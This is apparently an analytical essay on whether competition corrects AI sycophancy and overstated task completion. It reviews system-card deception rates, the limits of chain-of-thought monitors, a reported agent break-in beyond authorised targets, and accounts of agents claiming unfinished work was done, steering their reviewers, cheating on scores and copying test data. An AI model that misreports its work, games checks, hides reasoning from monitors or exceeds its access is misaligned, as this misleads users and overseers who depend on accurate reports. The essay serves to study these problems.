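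Two months earlier, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI had said it cared more about whether people got what they came for than about how long they stayed. It also said it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. But the sycophantic April update had also done well on daily return. A count of returning users doesn't show whether they came back for good advice or for praise.

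OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though developers could still build products on it. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that feedback from people who liked it had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Customers could now select a friendly style or adjust the model's warmth. Fortune (2026) reported another user backlash and estimated that 0.1% might be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number may well be higher, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily use in the hundreds of millions. The percentage also understates demand among people who could choose GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

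OpenAI kept the less sycophantic model as its default and eventually retired the old one despite the protests, which gives some reason for optimism. But it had to keep the older model running for six months and do more work on personality, while worrying about lost users. Some of what customers wanted was legitimate. A warm answer can be accurate, and OpenAI says that some subscribers valued GPT-4o for creative work. Noshin and colleagues found that people coping with trauma or isolation often sought affirmation on purpose.

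Later changes show that complaints about style are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a March 2026 update that responded to user feedback partly by removing unnecessary caveats. Two weeks later, another update cut teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Cutting the teasing phrases seems a clear improvement, but removing caveats is harder to judge, because a caveat may be padding or may be the only indication that an answer is uncertain, and customers may dislike both.

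### False reports of finished work

The closest case to the file review is o3, GPT-5's predecessor among OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI acknowledges that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it hadn't. The company thinks that training a model against fallible graders can teach it to make such false claims.

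For the reasoning version of GPT-5, OpenAI built tasks that the model could not fully complete and rewarded it for saying so. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware that was missing. In other tasks, the web tools returned errors, or the user asked about an image without attaching one. OpenAI then measured how often the model deceived the user in similar situations, counting an answer as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

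The table adds results for the next two reasoning models, taken from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025). Lower figures are better. The last row gives the rate an automated monitor found in ordinary ChatGPT use.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
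| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54–89% |
| Ordinary use | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The first two columns come from one document and the last two from another, and OpenAI may have changed its tests in between. Comparing columns from the same document is therefore safer than comparing across the whole row.

The change from o3 to GPT-5 is the best evidence here that a developer can correct a failure that pleases overseers. Deception on the impossible coding tasks fell by almost two thirds, and GPT-5 did better on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. Deception also fell by more than half in ordinary use, so the improvement extended beyond the situations OpenAI had constructed. It is less clear that the market caused the improvement, because OpenAI doesn't say how far customer complaints prompted the work, and its own staff had been monitoring chains of thought for misbehaviour.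 Still, OpenAI has a commercial reason to care, since an agent whose reports are unreliable is a worse product.

Later results are less reassuring. When the image was missing, GPT-5.2 answered anyway in 54% of cases if the prompt allowed an explanation and in 89% if it required a strict format, such as a single integer. OpenAI says this happened partly because the model prioritized the required format over saying that the image was missing. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.1 answered in only 34% of cases with either kind of prompt.

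The strict format also shows how a customer's needs can favour the false answer. Software that expects an integer may fail at once if it receives a sentence about a missing image, but it carries on if it receives an invented number, and the customer may never know anything was wrong. OpenAI lists the trade-off between following instructions strictly and other aims of alignment as unresolved.

The rise on impossible coding tasks may matter less. In some of these tasks, the request didn't match the existing code, and GPT-5.2 tended to write a whole new program. OpenAI calls this unintended but arguably benign, because the model tried to do the work instead of claiming success without trying.

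After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. It later released GPT-5.2 even though the model did worse than GPT-5.1 on three of the six deception measures OpenAI published. Perhaps OpenAI gave more weight to the drop in deception in ordinary use, from 7.7% to 1.6%.

The pressure to make GPT-5 more likeable may not explain GPT-5.1's high rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI says that the same feedback shaped GPT-5.2, which had the lowest rate of the four.

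### What the tests could detect

False claims are easy to catch in a test built on impossible tasks, because the examiner knows the model cannot have succeeded. Such a test reveals little about how a model reports a task that it could have finished but left two thirds done, as in the file review. The results also depend on the definition of deception. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, later adopted a stricter definition for its own impossible coding task, as it explains in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.

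For ordinary use, OpenAI had a monitor check the model's chain of thought for deception. If the model writes there that it could not run the tests, then tells the user that they passed, the monitor has a good chance of catching the contradiction. On a set of labelled conversations, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's alarms were correct and that it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. Both estimates depend on the labels being correct. If a model failed to detect a gap in its own work, its chain of thought would contain much less evidence for the monitor to find.

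The monitor may also work less well on some models than on others. In April 2026 OpenAI added a section to the online edition of the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reporting that GPT-5.2's chain of thought was somewhat less useful for monitoring than GPT-5's. Ignoring false alarms, GPT-5.2 would have been as deceptive as GPT-5 if the monitor had caught 64% of its deception instead of 84%, so the small difference between their measured rates is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 deceives less. The fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is probably real, because the monitor would have had to catch only about 17% of GPT-5.2's deception to account for it.

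A single rate can also hide changes in its parts. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.2 combines reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting how a task is graded, with invented citations, overconfident answers and several other faults. Coding models sometimes reward hack by special-casing a test, which means writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Special-casing could become more common while the combined rate fell.

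For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used a test closer to real delegated work. It took coding sessions from inside the company, stopped them partway, and had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each continue from the same point. A simulator supplied responses from outside tools so that neither model could do damage. A monitor then rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, although nearly all of the misalignment was of low severity. Both models reached severity level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4. GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own. A test with impossible tasks could easily miss this behaviour, because the work has been done, but by someone else. On ordinary ChatGPT prompts, some kinds of deception were more common than in GPT-5.4 and others were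 less common.

These repairs have not ended the problem across the industry, as the 2026 findings of Smyth and colleagues and of Greenblatt show.

The most complete correction in OpenAI's published results concerns a different failure, models going beyond their authorised targets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when facing a difficult or impossible task. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards and that Astra never did.

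The break-in was an embarrassing failure because it had an outside victim and became public. The test measures whether a model stays within its limits, but not whether it reports its work truthfully. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. According to Transformer, OpenAI also found that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. If so, monitoring that reasoning would be a weaker check on Astra than it was on o3.

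### The failures that nobody reported

Every correction described so far began with a failure that somebody noticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has 100 kinds of fault, people notice 30 of them, and the developer repairs 27. The repair rate in the public record is 90%, although 73 faults remain. If people had noticed only 10 and the developer had repaired 9, the rate would still be 90%, with 91 faults remaining. A high repair rate is therefore evidence that developers respond to the faults they know about, but it doesn't measure what share of all faults those are.

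Complaints are a sensible place to look for errors, but tests built from them too leave out conversations in which a user believed a false answer. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI measured factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as inaccurate. The new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, partly because it made more claims in each answer.

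A developer can find some faults without waiting for complaints. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, within a week of release because its automated tools had detected an increase in content flags. This monitoring works best when the developer already knows what to look for.

OpenAI measured how much that knowledge matters for its monitor of internal coding agents. It removed most or all of the description of one kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, then checked whether the monitor still caught examples of that kind. The monitor still rated 95% of serious cases at level 2 or higher, but it gave fewer than half of them the level 3 rating they deserved. Human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so most serious misbehaviour of an unlisted kind would not have reached them. OpenAI says it is adding stages that would send unusual cases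 at levels 1 and 2 for closer review. The experiment used kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI had already identified, and the monitor may do worse on one that nobody has thought of.

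## Experiments on what users choose and what competition selects

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that, in the human preference data used for RLHF, people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user to a more accurate one. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), models trained on such data learn that agreement earns higher ratings.

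Experiments can directly test whether customers come back to a chatbot, a decision that raters paid to compare answers don't make. Because researchers set how far each chatbot agrees with its user, they can also see what people failed to notice, which is an advantage over the public record of repairs.

### A validating chatbot against a disapproving one

Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported two such experiments in a 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Their journal version, published in *Science* in March 2026, added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

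The researchers first tested 11 leading models already in use on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. Half of them talked to a version instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half to a version instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

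In the live chat, people rated the validating version's answers 9% higher in quality. They trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The 13% difference may partly reflect a dislike of unfair criticism. The disapproving chatbot was not an honest adviser, because it condemned users whatever the facts. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so it was presumably unfair to many people. This objection is weaker for the experiments with written scenarios, where the forum had found the author at fault, and one of those also produced a 13% difference. But in every experiment the alternative to validation was disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge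 that they had no neutral condition, and explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval. They also recorded only what people said they would do.

Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described their chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and did so about equally often whether it had validated or condemned them. Someone who thinks she has heard an impartial opinion has no reason to complain, so market correction stops before anyone notices a failure. General scepticism about AI didn't protect participants either. When the researchers told some of them that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI, those told it came from an AI trusted it less but were influenced just as much.

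Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. That may be right, but a preference for validation over condemnation doesn't establish it. The conclusion holds only if customers prefer today's products to a more honest alternative, or want even more flattery than they already get.

### A little more flattery than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared two chatbots that differed much less. They recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and used 30 decision tasks that economists had assembled for other research. The tasks included dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much to give a stranger. Many paid real money.

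Each person completed ten tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or chatted for a few minutes with one of two chatbots before deciding. The researchers wrote the baseline chatbot's instructions to imitate consumer products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic chatbot had the same instructions plus one sentence telling it to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each chatbot ran on GPT-4o in about half its conversations and on GPT-5.2 in the rest.

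A separate model measured sycophancy by reading each conversation and counting the points the chatbot raised for and against the participant's leaning. In the baseline condition, 62% of the points favoured that leaning, and the extra sentence raised this to 77%.

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot for usefulness and enjoyment on five-point scales and said whether they wanted the same one for a future task. The researchers carried out that choice for a random 1% of participants. The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment, and participants asked for it again 1.5 percentage points less often, against an average of 65%. These differences are tiny, and the last is significant only at the 10% level, but they count against the idea that users always want more flattery. The model made a larger difference than sycophancy did, as participants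 chose GPT-5.2 about 5.6 percentage points more often than GPT-4o.

Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, although about two thirds did so less than the baseline chatbot. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.136), meaning a slope at least this large would appear about 14% of the time if there were no trend. Even if the trend is real, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic chatbot.

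This is fairly good evidence against a race among developers to flatter users, but it is no evidence of correction. First replies did not visibly lean less towards the user over more than two years of competition, even though OpenAI was publicly embarrassed over sycophancy during that time.

The baseline chatbot was also useful. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to it made smaller errors than people who decided alone. Across all the tasks, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would drive them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that a chatbot which mostly agrees with its user still mentions things the user had overlooked, and that these points carry more weight. They found little support for other explanations, such as the extra time people spent thinking.

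### A preferred level of agreement

Both studies can be right about what users want, because they made different comparisons. The live chat in the study by Cheng and colleagues compared praise with blame, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a moderately agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one. The topics also differed. Someone describing a quarrel has their self-respect at stake and is not paid to be accurate, whereas someone estimating a tax bill may earn a bonus for getting it right. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions closer to a person's identity.

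Demand may also peak at a moderate level of agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users are happiest when 65% of a chatbot's points favour their leaning, and that their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from that level:

dissatisfaction = (s − 65)²

where s is the percentage of points in the user's favour. A chatbot at 62% then scores 9 and one at 77% scores 144, so users prefer the less sycophantic of the two. A chatbot that condemns them, at 10%, scores 3,025, so the same users much prefer the one at 77% to that. One set of tastes produces both results.

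Conlon and Schwardmann remark that companies may already be matching the level of sycophancy their users prefer. If so, market correction stops at that level. A developer whose model is at 77% gains customers by moving down to 65%, and the GPT-4o rollback looks like a correction of this kind. But if balanced advice on some question would put s at 50%, a developer that moves from 65% to 50% becomes more accurate, raises dissatisfaction from 0 to 225, and loses customers. Unlike the sellers in the models of pandering, this developer may lose business even if the buyer can tell who is right, because she also wants agreement.

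The share of supporting points does not itself measure accuracy, because an honest chatbot should mostly support a user's leaning when the leaning is correct and mostly oppose it when it is badly mistaken. The honest share therefore changes from one question to the next, while a user's preference for agreement may change much less. The two would conflict most when the user is most wrong.

The curve gives some reason for optimism because demand is nearly flat around its peak. A developer that moved from 65% to 60% would raise dissatisfaction by only 25, so one with another reason to improve, such as a regulator, a lawsuit or its own standards, could improve somewhat without losing much demand. The very small differences that Conlon and Schwardmann measured between their two chatbots would fit such a curve.

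Nobody has found the level of sycophancy that users like most. Conlon and Schwardmann tested nothing less sycophantic than their baseline, so their results are also consistent with users preferring a more balanced chatbot. In that case the market would reward further correction, and it would be unclear why 54 models all lean the same way. Testing a chatbot that presents both sides evenly, on both tasks and quarrels, would show whether users prefer it to the baseline. The test would be harder to set up for quarrels because readers often mistook neutrality for approval.

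### When users feel surer than they should

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study rated each chatbot soon after deciding. They could judge how helpful the conversation felt, but they weren't told before rating it whether they had been right. The table compares each chatbot with deciding alone, in standard deviations, adjusted for differences between tasks and between people.

| Effect of the chat | Baseline | More sycophantic |
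|---|---|---|
| Size of error, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Certainty, tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings | −0.21 | −0.04 |

The more sycophantic chatbot seems to have reduced errors less while making people more certain. The difference in certainty is clear on tasks without a correct answer, but it could easily be chance on tasks with one. The difference in errors is only suggestive (p = 0.09), and weaker still without the adjustments (p = 0.54). If it is real, users of the more sycophantic chatbot lost about two thirds of the gain in accuracy and felt no less sure of their answers.

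They nevertheless rated it slightly less useful. Feeling certain evidently did not fully determine how much people valued the advice, and some of them may have sensed that they were getting less from it. This gives optimists some support, but the signal was extremely weak and came from a comparison in which the chatbot's reassurance was often easy to see. In one transcript, it told a participant to trust her instinct and added "you've got this".

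The two underlying models also responded differently to the extra sentence. With GPT-4o, the more sycophantic chatbot still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.09 standard deviations. With GPT-5.2 it did not, even though GPT-5.2 had done at least as well as GPT-4o under the baseline instructions. The newer model was apparently better at reassuring people when told to. Two models cannot establish a trend, but the result is a reason to doubt that sycophancy will be harmless in more capable systems.

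Batista and Griffiths found a much larger gap between confidence and truth. They gave 557 people a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another three numbers from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1.

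Most people begin with a guess that is too narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two". If the chatbot answers with 8-10-12, the new numbers fit both the guess and the real rule. Someone who thinks the chatbot picked them at random from everything the rule allows should then become much more confident in the guess. Even numbers up to 100 form 125,000 possible three-number sequences, but only 48 of these go up by two, so 8-10-12 is about 2,600 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. This reasoning is sound, but it wrongly assumes a random choice, when the chatbot chose the numbers to suit the guess.

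Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Suppose a user states each hypothesis with a probability equal to her confidence in it, and the chatbot replies with an example that the stated hypothesis would produce. The examples then arrive as often as her existing beliefs predict, so on average they can't move those beliefs toward the truth. But any one user keeps receiving support for the guess she happened to make, and becomes steadily surer of it even if she has no bias of her own.

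In the experiment, 5.9% of people using the chatbot with its default behaviour found the rule, and their confidence rose by 5 points. When the chatbot gave out even numbers from a prepared list, regardless of the person's guess, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 57 points. With a chatbot told to praise people enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than the default, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the tone.

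Batista and Griffiths's result doesn't contradict the gain in accuracy that Conlon and Schwardmann report. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who had a chatbot with people who had none, while Batista and Griffiths compared chatbots with one another. A chatbot can also explain the calculation in the tax problem, but in the number puzzle it can only provide evidence, so its value depends entirely on how it selects that evidence. The puzzle is abstract and participants had little at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use.

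The experiment was not designed to measure demand, but its dropout rates offer some evidence about it. Of those who received numbers from the prepared list, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. The useful evidence was discouraging, and some people seem to have preferred to stop.

Batista and Griffiths also describe a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and raised their opinion of their own intelligence. Participants rated the sycophantic answers higher and were more willing to use those chatbots again, as Cheng and colleagues also found. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, though, the standard models in that study had no effect on political attitudes. The harm came from chatbots deliberately made sycophantic,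 so the study better supports a warning about products developers could sell than a claim about their current ones.

### Training a model to win customers

These experiments hold the chatbot fixed and observe the user. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models to win an audience and then checked how honest the models remained. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

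GPT-4o-mini simulated all the customers, voters and readers by playing 20 different characters. For each product, candidate or story, the model being trained wrote two messages and the characters chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning messages. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the characters would think of both messages. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

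El and Zou then compared each trained model head-to-head with its original version on new material, and used GPT-4o to check for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in wins | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
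| Sales pitches | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehood increased in five of the six rows. When El and Zou also counted other harms, such as populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, they found increases in nine of ten cases. In one example, a phone-style pitch for a watch case gained a "soft and flexible silicone material" that was not in the product description. In another, a post about a bombing gave the number of dead as 80 instead of 78.

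The percentages in the paper's abstract sound more dramatic, partly because they are relative increases from low rates. With text feedback, for example, Llama's misleading pitches rose 14%, from 2.3 in a hundred to 2.6. The abstract also pairs this 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from a different training method.

Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a win, those pitches could explain only about 0.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain in win rate. Unless GPT-4o missed a great deal of deception, most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. A developer who noticed the false claims could probably remove them and keep nearly all the sales. Qwen's social media posts are less reassuring, because the added falsehoods could account for as much as 3.1 points of its 7.5-point gain. Llama's posts, however,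 became both more popular and more accurate, so competition does not always favour falsehood.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The simulation had predicted almost exactly this share, so the model had not learned only to please GPT-4o-mini. The test is weaker evidence about deception, because participants said which pitch would make them more likely to buy but never received a product.

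The simulated customers had the same limitation. They saw two pitches and no product description, so they could not detect an invented feature or punish it later. El and Zou in effect set q, the chance of discovery in the earlier inequality, at zero. Their experiment shows what selection does when buyers judge only the promise. This matters for the argument about markets because a real customer who ordered the watch case would find out what it was made of on opening the parcel, and could return it or leave a bad review. To measure how much of the deception this would remove, researchers would have to follow real buyers through returns, reviews and repeat purchases, and compare goods whose faults show on arrival with goods whose faults stay hidden.

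## Overstated task completion and research progress

A person who delegates work to an AI receives something to inspect, unlike the simulated buyers in El and Zou's experiment, so overstatement should be riskier for the developer. How much riskier depends on how well people can judge the work in the time they spend checking it.

### Judging answers against the clock

In a widely known early experiment on this question, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models with RLHF and compared how well people could judge the models' output before and after training (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

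In the reading task, evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, computing students saw a problem and a program, and had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

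RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but human evaluators approved their output more often. The table shows how often evaluators approved the model's output on questions it got wrong both before and after training. The last column gives the rise in approval across all questions, in percentage points.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Rise in overall approval |
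|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

The programming result shows how this can happen without any plan to deceive. In a pilot, evaluators wrote about two simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. After training, its incorrect programs could pass all the tests an evaluator thought of. They were also harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on those tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

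*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later reported serious problems in the original study's code. The stories in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the software cut them to roughly 480 before passing them to the model. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

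Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They restored the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the truncation back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so they report that reward hacking had already disappeared. That conclusion depends on their definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall and so excludes a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at chance.

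The original team replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, although the paper hadn't mentioned it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so the observed rise in false approvals still stands. But it is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a competent developer would let the model read the question's source. It is perhaps most useful as an accidental experiment in which the model could not find the truth and the grader could not check it, so training could improve little besides persuasiveness. Those conditions were a mistake in a reading test, but they may be normal on tasks that are hard to check.

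Two later papers support the general concern with different methods. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. *RLHS* (2025) compared ordinary RLHF with training on hindsight feedback, given after a simulation of the advice's consequences. Ordinary RLHF received higher immediate ratings, but hindsight training received higher later ratings and led to better outcomes for users. Developers therefore have at least one promising remedy where outcomes can be simulated or observed soon enough.

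### What one expert saw in Claude

People usually call a false report dishonest only if the speaker knew better. It is hard to say what "knew" means for a model, but it helps to check whether the model's context (the text available to it when it wrote) contained evidence against the report, and whether the model gives the right answer when asked directly. If neither is true, the model may be unable to see what is wrong with its work, and a more capable successor might correct the fault without any training in honesty.

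Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research describes many cases where models claimed to have finished a task despite having evidence that they hadn't. He worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then said it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially when nobody would notice right away. Its reports listed the completed work at length, sometimes with tick marks, but left out the gaps or mentioned them where a reader could easily miss them. In one case, a model ran a script to set up new computers, received error messages showing that the script had failed, and told Greenblatt that the task was done.

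In his fullest example, he wanted to make a Python program asynchronous, so that it could work on other tasks while waiting for a slow one, and to allow interruptions at various points. Opus 4.5 wrote a plan that included these changes and tests of them. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add the interruptions, and it tested none of its changes. The existing tests still passed because they ran code that hadn't changed.

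The report called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. This described the files accurately but made unfinished work sound like a design decision. The model didn't mention the problem when Greenblatt asked how the code worked, but when he asked whether it had made the program asynchronous, it said it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it again did only part of the job without saying so.

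The direct answer suggests that inability doesn't explain the report, though it may still explain some of the unfinished work. Greenblatt suspects that the model avoided changing the tests because training had punished models for tampering with them, and he calls the episode a mixture of alignment and capability problems. The best evidence against reading his essay as a description of deliberate lying is that the models generally admit gaps readily when asked, since a model trying to protect a lie would presumably keep lying. He also had not seen these models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way.

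One of his remedies came close to producing such a lie. He set up software that kept the agent from stopping until it printed a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. Sometimes the agent printed the statement when it wasn't true. It is hard to tell whether the agent was willing to deceive or had a habit of producing whatever text ends the session, but either way the statement would mislead a customer who relied on it.

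### Reviewers who believe the write-up

A busy manager might ask a second AI to check the first one's work. If this worked well, customers could detect far more failures at little cost, and the market could then correct many more of them. Greenblatt found that this kind of review helped on fairly straightforward tasks, particularly when he told the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions.

On harder tasks, write-ups persuaded reviewers that an agent had achieved things it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Across several attempts at the same task, reviewers' ratings could have surprisingly little to do with real progress, because attempts that involved cheating accomplished less but looked better.

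In one project, several agents worked in parallel to raise a numerical score, and Greenblatt had another model compare their approaches and merge them. One approach scored much higher because it blatantly cheated. The merging model didn't point this out and spent time combining that approach with the others, though it identified the cheating at once when asked. It had not produced any of the approaches, so defending its own work can't explain the omission. It may have learned to present work favourably in general, or it may not have treated the cheating as important until someone asked.

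Greenblatt eventually reduced the problem with checklists, fresh reviewers and an extra agent that split the work into smaller tasks. These measures slowed the work and introduced new problems. Customers can therefore get some protection through extra effort, but a customer who never suspects a problem has no reason to make that effort.

Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often than Opus 4.5. Greenblatt attributes most of this to its larger context window, which grew from 200,000 tokens to a million. The older model often stopped just before it ran out of context. If he is right, reports became more accurate mainly because the model finished more of the work, and much of the old behaviour could return on harder tasks. He also saw more brazen cheating from Opus 4.6, but this may be because he had started giving it different tasks.

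### How far the observations go

A detailed account like this can show that a behaviour occurs and help explain it, but can't establish how common it is. Greenblatt pushes agents to the limit of their abilities, often without supervision for long periods and on work unlike ordinary software development. He says this probably makes the failures more frequent and more visible, and he expects fewer of them in ordinary coding where the user stays closely involved. His own projects also changed over the period in which he compared models. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding agent oversold its work less but was weaker on loosely specified tasks.

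Memory and selection may bias the account in either direction. It may overstate the problem because users remember an agent that wasted a day, or understate it because they can't describe a false report they still believe.

Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about 45% likely that it would be almost entirely gone. Both estimates concern tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he used, so finishing last year's projects would not be enough to fulfil the forecast. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work.

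He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where checking may not be much easier than doing the work. He doubted that commercial incentives alone would fix it there. The forecast runs until April 2027 and is consistent with the market correcting most of the failures customers notice, while the rest persist mainly in the work customers are least able to judge.

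### Counting false reports

In 2026, a developer built a small test for the same behaviour after encountering it while improving a spam filter. The filter ran on a language model whose prompt contained a few labelled example messages. When he asked an AI assistant for new and more varied examples, it copied messages from the filter's test set into the prompt. The filter then scored better on the test set because the prompt contained the answers.

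He recreated the situation for four models with 20 runs each, and afterwards told every model that some of its examples looked identical to the test cases.

| Model | Runs with copied test cases | Copying disclosed | Copied again after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

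In one of the cases where the assistant copied again, it agreed with the complaint, promised new examples and then supplied the same test set. All four models could write original spam messages, so inability probably doesn't explain the copying, though a model might have misunderstood what the developer wanted. The two results with no copying favour the optimist, but 20 runs can't rule out a modest problem. A model that copied in 14% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of showing no copying in 20 runs. Sonnet 5 also followed the wording patterns of the test messages quite closely without repeating them.

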